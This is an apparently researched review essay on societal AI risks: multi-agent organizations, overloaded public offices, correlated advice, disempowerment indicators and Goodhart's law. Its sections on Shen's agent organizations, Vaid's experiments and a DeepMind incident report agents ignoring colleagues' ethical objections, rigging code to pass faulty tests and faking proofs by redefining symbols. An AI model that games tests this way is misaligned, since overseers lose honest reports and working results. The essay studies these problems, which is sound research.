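*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how a single AI agent and an organization of agents running on the same model handled 12 business tasks. Ten of the tasks asked for a consulting proposal on a problem that had led real companies into trouble with US regulators, such as how to raise a bank's profits. The other two asked for software. One was a news recommender built from data in which fake stories tended to attract more views, and the other was a policy for treating sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

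The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic trained to follow a published set of principles. The organizations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model scored the consulting proposals against those principles from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters also judged 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the organizations' proposals 0.38 for ethics on average and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

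Transcripts suggest two causes. The organizations split each job into narrow pieces, so an agent working on financial projections or web searches had no reason to think about the whole plan. And when an agent did raise an ethical concern, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the organizations' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because the newer model improved the single agent and the organization equally. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tried showed no consistent gap between single agents and organizations. The tasks deliberately set profit against ethics, so the results show that good behavior can disappear in a group, but not how often it does.

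A harmful system can also be made of parts that are not agents. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot. When an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, one component retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the momentary complaint leads to a formal report. Different companies may supply the components, so nobody sees the whole chain. Improving one component may not improve the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of more accurate classifications that perfect a system of automated surveillance.

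### An office that can read 300 filings a week

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, agree with Freedman that public offices rely on the effort of writing to limit how much of it they receive. That limit is fragile. After the 2020 US election, activists' records requests forced Maricopa County to take staff away from running elections. With AI, one person could produce a similar number of requests. The paper reports no experiment, but a simple calculation shows how the problem would work.

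Suppose a planning office can review 300 filings a week and used to receive 250, so the staff read them all. Twenty of those filings contained something that ought to affect a decision, such as the footpath. Residents then start using AI assistants, and the office receives 2,000 filings a week. Every filing is accurate, polite and acceptable under the rules, so the assistants would pass any test of their letters. AI also helps new people take part, so 40 of the filings now contain something important.

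If the staff read the filings in order, the backlog grows by 1,700 a week. After ten weeks it reaches 17,000, and a new filing waits more than a year. If they read a random 300 each week, each filing has a 15% chance of being read, and they see about 6 of the 40 important ones. Residents send twice as many important filings as before, but the office reads 70% fewer of them.

The office could charge a fee. If the fee stopped 90% of the 1,960 routine filings and half of the important ones, the staff could read all 216 that remained. They would again see 20 important filings a week, but only from people willing and able to pay. An AI filter might do better. If it passed on 90% of the important filings and 13% of the others, the staff would receive about 291 filings, including 36 important ones, and the office would be better informed than it was before AI. The outcome therefore depends on whether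 the office uses a fee or a filter, which tests of the residents' assistants would not examine.

The same office shows how a small change can have a large effect. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a filing spends an average of

1/(300 − n) weeks

in the office when n filings arrive each week. That is a fiftieth of a week for 250 filings, a tenth for 290 and a whole week for 299. Beyond 300, the wait keeps growing. An assistant that led residents to file 10% more would go almost unnoticed in a town with 250 filings a week, but it would overload the office in a town with 280. The assistant would behave identically in both towns. Großmann gives a similar example from computer security, in which an AI system explains an unfamiliar piece of software to a small group of hackers. Each explanation is acceptable by itself, but together they may be all the group needs for an attack it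 would otherwise have abandoned.

Real offices have had milder trouble so far. Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and that some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 14 of the 84 examples they studied, governments responded by making submissions harder. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most surges but to disadvantage poorer and less digitally skilled people. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring US federal civil cases without a lawyer, estimates that 13.9% of recent complaints not written on a standard form show signs of AI drafting. It also finds that more people took part, but their results in court did not improve.

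Limited human attention can also make AI's effects smaller than tests suggest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved changes to code) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

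Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code before release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. To see what this implies, let A be the AI's contribution and H the human contribution, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. Output is then

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

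Doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited A would raise it by only 26%. The developers chose whether to adopt AI, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, though its checks with other coding tools support the result. A model's score on a coding test would predict commits well, but finished software much less well.

### When everyone asks the same model

Groups often make better decisions than their members because individual mistakes cancel out. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues apply to AI, shows that this depends on people making mistakes independently.

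Suppose a council follows the majority of 11 advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. Now suppose some advisers repeat the answer of an AI model that is right 80% of the time.

| Advisers who follow the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 6 or more | 80% |

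The model is more accurate than any of the advisers, and the council becomes slightly more accurate when the first adviser follows it. But once six follow it, the council is right only as often as the model. A test of the model would show 80% accuracy in every row.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that real advisers were never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and saw the same evidence. They think AI is different because people consult it privately and throughout the day, so nobody can publicly correct a shared error as a rival newspaper could. However, assistants also adapt to their users and may reinforce what each user already believes, which would move people's opinions apart instead of together. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say it is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, because it depends on how personal the assistants become, how firmly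 people hold their views and what companies find profitable.

### How an accepted cheat becomes normal

AI systems increasingly build on one another's work, so an uncorrected mistake or trick can become an example for others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a wrong test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to rig their code to pass, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

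When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents all ran on the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both signals that cheating is allowed and shows other agents a method that works. The evidence supports both explanations. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still used the method.

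Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so limiting what agents pass on might reduce this effect.

Something similar has happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that a group of theorem-proving agents shared a library, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to it. One agent found a way to redefine symbols so that an unproven claim became trivially true. Other agents then came across the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

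Causes are harder to identify in a real incident than in an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents may have found a shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board attracted agents that were already trying to cheat, as well as leading agents to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in most experiments by planting the first cheat and choosing which agents would see it.

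### Why an ordinary randomized trial can mislead

In an ordinary randomized trial, researchers give a treatment to half of the participants and compare the two halves. This works only if one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call such effects interference.

Suppose 1,000 residents each write a letter to a council that reads only 300 of them, and officers are twice as likely to pick a letter written with AI. Researchers give an AI assistant to a random half of the residents. The council reads 200 of their letters and 100 of the others, so the assistant seems to raise a resident's chance of being read from 20% to 40%. But the users gained only because the council read fewer of their neighbors' letters. If everyone had the assistant, the council would still read 300 letters, and each resident's chance would be 30%, as it was before AI.

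Interference can also hide an effect. If residents who had the assistant shared useful facts about the site with residents who didn't, both groups would write better letters, and the trial would show little difference between them.

One solution is a cluster trial, in which researchers assign whole towns to have the assistant or not. The comparison then includes whatever residents do to one another. The drawback is that people in the same town tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional resident adds less information. With 40 towns, 500 residents in each and a correlation of 0.05 between residents of the same town, a trial of 20,000 people is about as informative as one with

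20,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 770

independent people. Adding towns helps much more than adding residents.

A saturation design also shows how the effect changes as AI spreads. As *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) describes, researchers first assign each cluster a share of people to treat, then randomly choose who within the cluster receives the treatment. This is what they would find in the letter example:

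| Residents with the assistant | Their letters read | Other letters read | All letters read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 48% | 24% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 75% | 34% | 17% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | – | 30% |

In every town where only some residents have the assistant, those who have it do twice as well as those who don't. Comparing towns with more and fewer users shows that this advantage comes from other people's losses and that the assistant doesn't benefit the town as a whole. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) makes a similar comparison in a simulation, between treated people, untreated people in the same cluster, and people in clusters where nobody received the treatment.

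Outside AI, researchers already use such designs. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites work on tax compliance and a two-stage experiment on school choice in India. Cluster experiments on AI are also starting to appear. The trial by Li and colleagues, in which a chatbot prepared people for a discussion, compared whole groups of three. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in each. The honest agents stayed silent in some networks and posted warnings about the faulty test in others. On one problem, three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of the remaining agents were cheating in the silent networks, compared with 12% in the networks with warnings. On another problem, none of the remaining agents cheated in any network. Vaid also compared two ways of linking the agents, but 12 networks were too few to show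 clearly which one spread cheating further.

In a separate experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats each agent saw, which comes closer to a saturation design. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated after seeing none, 86% after seeing one and 94% after seeing three. A study that compared one cheat with three would have missed nearly all of the effect. A study of AI in public offices could miss an effect in the same way if it started after most residents had begun to use AI. No saturation trial seems to have varied how many people in a town or workplace use AI, and such a trial will become harder to run as towns without AI become rare.

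Even whole towns may be too small to serve as clusters, because saturation designs normally assume that people affect only others in their own cluster. That assumption is reasonable for letters to a local council, but not for a national election or for a labor market in which AI in one city takes work from people in another.

### Simulated societies

Researchers cannot assign AI to some countries and withhold it from others, so simulation is an attractive alternative. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to use simulated publics to test whether AI reduces the variety of opinions or increases polarization. They also want public offices stress-tested with large volumes of AI-generated submissions.

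A simulation is easiest to trust when it contains the same things as the real system. Vaid's networks consist of AI models that companies also use for real programming, so the main doubt is whether the tasks are realistic. When a model plays a resident or a voter, researchers must also ask whether it behaves like one. In the studies of AI delegates described earlier, simulated groups agreed too easily, so a simulated town might settle the dispute over the bus depot while the real town was still arguing. Großmann also cites a study in which changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decisions. Researchers should therefore repeat each simulation in many different orders before they believe the result.

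Researchers could begin validating a simulated town with consultations held after the model's training data ended, so that the model could not have memorized the results. After adjusting the simulation to fit some towns, they would use it to predict what happened in others. They would need to check how much support varies between neighborhoods as well as the average. Support for a plan could average 60% in both the real and simulated towns, but range from 30% to 90% across real neighborhoods and only from 58% to 62% across simulated ones. The simulation would then have missed the neighborhoods most likely to fight the plan.

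Predicting the effect of a change is the hardest and most useful test of a simulation. A simulation can reproduce how people behave under today's rules and still be wrong about how they would respond to a new fee. Researchers could publish the simulation's forecast for each group of towns before a cluster trial began.

Vaid took a similar precaution by recording a range of expected results before each experiment. The simulation's forecast should also beat a simple guess, such as that nothing will change. If it did so for several different reforms, a council would have a reason to consult the simulation before trying another.

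Researchers could stress-test a planning office without simulating people. They could take a copy of the office's system, mix 40 real filings that are known to be important with 1,960 routine ones written by AI, and count how many of the 40 reach an officer. They could then repeat the test with a fee, a word limit or a different filter. This would show whether the office could still find important filings, such as the one about the footpath, but not how residents would react to the changes.

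### What tests of a single model can predict

Some harms simply add up, and tests of a single model predict these well. Suppose a speech recognition model gets 5% of sentences wrong for one group of speakers and 2% for another. If courts use it to transcribe a million sentences from each group, they can expect about 50,000 errors for the first group and 20,000 for the second. Multiplying the error rate by the number of sentences is enough here because one court's errors do not depend on another's.

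*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes real disparities of this kind. Speech recognition works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and models that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, are often more accurate on lighter skin. Testing the model can reveal both problems before deployment. But the number of errors in a transcript does not determine the number of unfair judgments, since a lawyer may correct some errors and a judge may rely on others. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the model, the organization that uses it and the effects on society. Neumann and Singh likewise want audits of whole systems to complement tests of models.

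Developers can also simulate some of a group's influence when testing one agent. Vaid told single agents that a submission counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated even though they had no teammates. Showing an agent a prepared record of other agents' cheats takes much less computation than running a network of 256. Given such a record, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not generalize, though, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

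The model is also often the easiest thing to change. Shen and colleagues nearly closed the ethics gap in two of their three settings by switching to a newer model, without reorganizing the agents. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update without having to persuade each user to behave differently. By contrast, the governments in Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases would have to change their services one at a time.

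In the bus depot case, a developer could train its assistant to ask residents which concern matters most to them and to put that concern first in the letter. Testing the assistant alone could show whether it did this, and the change would help wherever officers read only the first page. But if the office received 2,000 letters and picked 300 at random to read, the letter about the footpath would have only a 15% chance of being read.

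## Indicators of human influence over institutions

Researchers can find out whether a planning office still reads what residents send by measuring that office. Finding out whether people are losing influence across a whole country requires measuring many institutions for years. Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among the responses they propose in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but they warn that researchers often have no outside reference point. For example, nobody knows of a country whose level of human influence is already established and could be used to check a new measure.

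Researchers can examine an indicator's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. A valid indicator of human influence should fall when people lose influence and stay roughly the same when only something else changes, such as tariffs or the accuracy of the AI.

### Labor's share of income

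Companies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work, so labor's share of income is an obvious candidate for measuring human influence over them. It is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947. S&P Global (2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s, 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020.

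AI may not explain the record low, since labor's share also dropped in the 2000s, long before language models could do anyone's job. Economists at the New York Fed (2026) compared the decline since the pandemic with earlier periods and found similar dynamics. Joel Prakken, a business economist, argues that labor's share, measured correctly, has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. One correction he considers important is to subtract customs duties, which have risen sharply, from total output. Suppose businesses produce $100 of output and pay their workers $53. If $2 of that output goes to the government as duties, workers receive 53% of the total but 54.1% of what is left for workers and owners to divide. A new tariff can therefore lower the uncorrected share even if businesses need workers as much as before.

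The labor share also depends on how it is defined. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a Commerce Department measure, which divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income. Owners of capital received only part of the other half. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, calculates that they earn at most 24 cents of each dollar, because some of the rest is depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines, which nobody receives as income. The 24 cents include 6.7 cents that went to the owners of proprietorships and partnerships, and the newsletter post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* explains that it is unclear whether such income is wages or profit. The latest figures also change after publication. The statistics bureau had already announced a record low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter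 2026*, so it must have revised that number upward before it called 53.0% the lowest.

Even a perfect figure for total pay would not show how it is divided among workers. If nine out of ten workers take a pay cut from $10 an hour to $5 while the tenth gets a raise from $10 to $55, total pay stays the same, but most workers have probably lost bargaining power. People could also grow richer from investments or government payments while having less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These measures would come closer to measuring control, but no statistical agency seems to publish them.

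### Taxes and voters

A government that depends on taxes from work has a reason to keep people employed and willing to pay. Treasuries already publish figures on this dependence, and in the 2024 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of US federal revenue. But individual income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains, so a stock market boom could keep that percentage high while wages shrank. The figure also doesn't show whether officials listen to the taxpayers they need. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a healthy democracy, which is presumably why Douglas includes it among the cases to study in his list of *Gradual Disempowerment* projects.

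Responsiveness to voters is a more direct indicator. Political scientists estimate it by comparing opinion surveys with what governments later do. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this for 1,779 proposed US policy changes between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of affluent people and organized groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no effect. Other researchers dispute this, partly because rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. So even the level of responsiveness before AI is uncertain.

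The measured agreement between policy and public opinion could also rise because the government has changed people's opinions, so a state that used AI to persuade citizens to accept its decisions would look more responsive. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. A law's length is easy to measure, but a longer law may just contain more protections.

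### How often people change an AI's decision

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often human reviewers inside an organization change an AI's recommendations, how much time people have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Organizations could calculate the rate of changed recommendations from their own records, but there seems to be no public time series.

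A fall in the rate at which reviewers change an AI's recommendations can be good or bad. Suppose an AI makes recommendations on planning applications, and reviewers change only the ones they recognize as wrong. The rate could fall because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because reviewers recognize fewer of them.

| | At first | The AI improves | Reviewers stop checking carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
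| Recommendations that are wrong | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Recommendations changed | 8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 2% | 0.4% | 8.4% |

The indicator drops from 8% to 1.6% either way. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests telling the two apart by sending reviewers recommendations they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. A commenter added that an organization can also fail after a reviewer spots the problem, because it responds slowly or worries about legal liability. The planted recommendations should therefore go through the whole procedure, and someone should withdraw them just before they take effect.

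*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes tracking how large minimal decisive coalitions are, who belongs to them and how decisive power is distributed. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a question if its members agree, and it is minimal if it needs every one of them. Under majority rule, any three members of a five-person committee form a minimal coalition, so there are ten, all of them human. If the committee adds two AI members and requires four votes out of seven, there are 35 minimal coalitions, and only five are entirely human.

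This measure works well when an AI has a vote. It is much harder to apply to agenda control, in which the AI chooses the options people see and which Boudreaux considers the subtlest danger. If an AI shortlisted designs for the bus depot and none included a footpath, the five councillors could still vote as they liked, and a count of their votes would show no change. Researchers would need to know what the AI had left out.

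### Who produces what people read

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people, and how common and deep human-AI relationships become. The data are poor because most text carries no reliable record of who wrote it. Community Notes on X is an exception because its AI writers have identifiable accounts. R Street's figures imply that these accounts' share of displayed notes was about twice their share of all notes, so AI's measured share depends on whether researchers count all notes or only those displayed.

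Authorship is also an imperfect measure of influence. A resident who dictates her objection for an AI assistant to draft, then corrects the draft, has lost less influence than one who writes, in her own words, an opinion that a chatbot gave her. Surveys can provide some of the missing information. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey, run every two months, that covers whether employers expect workers to use AI and whether people turn to it for personal advice. Surveys may still miss some of AI's influence, because people may not notice that a chatbot has changed their minds.

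### What 1.5 million conversations show

For *Who's in Charge?*, a team from Anthropic worked with Douglas and David Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025.

A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's picture of reality or in which the user handed moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

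Severe potential to distort reality, such as by confirming a user's delusions, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. There were also signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

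Severe cases are so rare that small rating errors can distort the estimate of how often they occur. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a rater that always answered "mild" would also be within one level on everything except the severe cases. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

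The trend is uncertain too. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people leaving feedback may have changed over that period. Users approved of these conversations more often than average, so a company that watched only its satisfaction ratings would have had no warning.

The study measures individuals because privacy restrictions limited the team to single conversations. In one of its examples, a person who wants to save a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment, which misstates the person's position. Under the study's definition, that person is disempowered, but they would not be if the comment were accurate and no official ever read it. The study's rates could therefore fall to zero even as a planning office stopped reading public comments.

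### An index that nobody has published

An index combines several indicators into one number. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that another co-author, the head of the forecasting company Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called this very hard, because they would have to define what it means for a group to want something and work out what would have happened otherwise. They do not appear to have published it. Metaculus lists three indexes, which cover the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI in 2030 and threats to US democracy.

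The democracy index shows how such a project could work. The blog post *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* explains that forecasters estimate the probabilities of events such as a party keeping an opponent off the ballot in a 2026 state election, which they put at 3.5%. The index rises when these probabilities rise. This method requires events that somebody can later confirm, and gradual disempowerment may produce few of them, since elections could continue as normal while mattering less.

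Other projects measure related forms of influence. *The AI Power Disparity Index* concerns the power of the companies and other groups that shape AI, and the website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in society. But a rise in AI's influence does not prove a fall in people's influence, because both can grow together.

The same trend can support opposite conclusions. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) treats the growing use of AI agents as a gain in human agency, because workers spend less time carrying out tasks and more time directing them. Kulveit and colleagues might see the same growth as people leaving the roles that gave them influence. Microsoft sells AI agents, but its interpretation is reasonable for workers who do direct their agents. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests interviewing users and checking how well they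 can predict what a system will do. If workers could not predict or change their agents' decisions, Microsoft's interpretation would be hard to defend.

### How averaging decides the verdict

Suppose researchers solve these problems and give two countries scores from 0 to 1 for people's influence over the economy and over the government.

| | Economy | Government | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
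|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.474 |

The arithmetic mean, which adds the two scores and divides by two, puts Country A ahead. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the square root, puts Country B well ahead, so the researchers would reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on whether strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. In an arithmetic mean, a point gained in one area fully offsets a point lost in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that weakness in one area spreads to others. For example, people who lose their wages and live on government payments depend on the state, so they need influence over it more. If that is right, Country A's 0.1 puts its 0.9 at risk, and the geometric mean is the better choice. The United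 Nations switched its Human Development Index from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010, so that a high income would no longer fully offset poor health or schooling.

The geometric mean is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to errors in low scores. Correcting Country A's 0.1 to 0.05 would lower its arithmetic mean by 5% but its geometric mean by 29%.

Turning data into scores involves similar choices. If a labor share of 60% counts as 1, a share of 53% scores 0.88 when zero counts as 0, but only 0.65 when 40% counts as 0. Douglas also raises the problem of how to allow for things that are important but hard to measure. He notes that governments, which would be among the main users of such indicators, may have their own reasons to reduce people's influence. All of this can skew an index even before anyone tries to improve their score.

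An average of today's scores also cannot show whether people could regain influence they had lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that a low score on its agency measure describes one moment, while permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic way to regain agency. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A planning office could do this by switching off its AI for one week a year and counting how many of the important letters its staff still find.

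## Whether measures of societal health survive being optimized

A government that had an index of human influence would probably want to do more than watch it. It might pay cities that raised their scores, or require AI companies to train their models to raise them. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, make a proposal of this kind. They would build human well-being into what AI systems maximize:

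αΠ + βF

Here Π is a conventional aim such as profit or engagement, and F combines scores for six kinds of well-being, from physical to planetary. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant.

In such a scheme, F is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

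### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest, but it is unavoidable. Every imperfect proxy contains error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate them. If a government rewards the ten cities whose residents are most likely to say that the council listens, some will win because the survey happened to reach their happier residents.

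In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A rise in voter turnout from 50% to 70% is normally a good sign, but turnout of 99.9% usually means the government has left voters no real choice.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Cities with strong neighborhood groups may have both crowded public meetings and attentive councils. If another city pays people to attend, its meetings will fill up, but its council won't listen any more than before.

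In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes. A developer who learns that the council approves projects with many letters of support can have an AI write the letters. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

The variants often occur together, but they need different remedies. Surveying more residents would reduce the role of luck in the city rankings but would do nothing about the developer's letters.

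### How much of an apparent gain is real

Suppose city councils' true responsiveness to residents averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A city's score is its true level plus a random survey error with the same standard deviation. If both follow bell curves, a city that scores 70 has an expected true level of only 60, half its apparent lead over the average. The top-scoring tenth of cities would appear to be about 25 points above average but would really be about 12 points above it. If the government surveyed them again, their average score would fall by about 12 points even though nothing had changed.

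Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. The real share of the gain is

variance of the goal / (variance of the goal + variance of the error)

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation of the error would raise the real share from 50% to 80%.

With errors like these, optimization achieves less than it seems to, but it does no harm. Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose the survey is exactly right for 9,990 towns out of 10,000, and a reporting fault adds 100 points to each of the other ten. The 1,000 highest-scoring towns are about 17 points better than average, but the ten highest-scoring towns are the ones with the fault, and they are no better than average. Anyone who checked the survey beforehand would have found a correlation of 0.95 between scores and true levels.

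El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how common extreme errors are. When errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens very slowly among the top scorers. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the correlation can turn negative, so that further optimization does harm. For errors of this second kind, they calculate as a rough guide that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 should not be used to select more narrowly than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few social indicators could come near.

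### What happens when AI optimizes a proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. They call a proxy hackable if one way of behaving can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. In their example, a robot's owner cares equally about having the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms, though the owner values it less. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on it while being worth less to the owner.

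That reward fails once the robot can randomize which rooms it cleans. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten scores only 0.9, although it is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an AI can choose any behavior, including random mixtures, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviors exactly as the true goal does or rate them all the same.

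Unhackability is a demanding standard, because a proxy fails it if there is even one case where the proxy rises while the true goal falls, even if no optimizer would ever reach that case. Useful safe proxies can also exist when the AI has a limited list of options. A council choosing among five consultation procedures may therefore be able to safely use a measure that would fail if an AI could invent any procedure.

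Gao and colleagues measured how the failure develops. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large model that scores text as the true standard and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against the imitations. At first the true score rose too, but later it fell while the imitation's score kept rising. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed

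d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks when d is α/2β, and by α/β the whole gain is gone. Proxies trained on more data held up better. Bell-curve errors alone would never make the true score fall, so the imitations must have failed in some worse way.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training a legal reasoning model against a proxy raised its proxy score on 84 test questions but lowered its accuracy. Its answers contained more citations and jargon and avoided reaching a conclusion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a version with additional reinforcement learning. Special training may not be necessary, since *Reward Hacking in Language Model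 Agents* (2026) found that leading models with no training on the task earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety goals.

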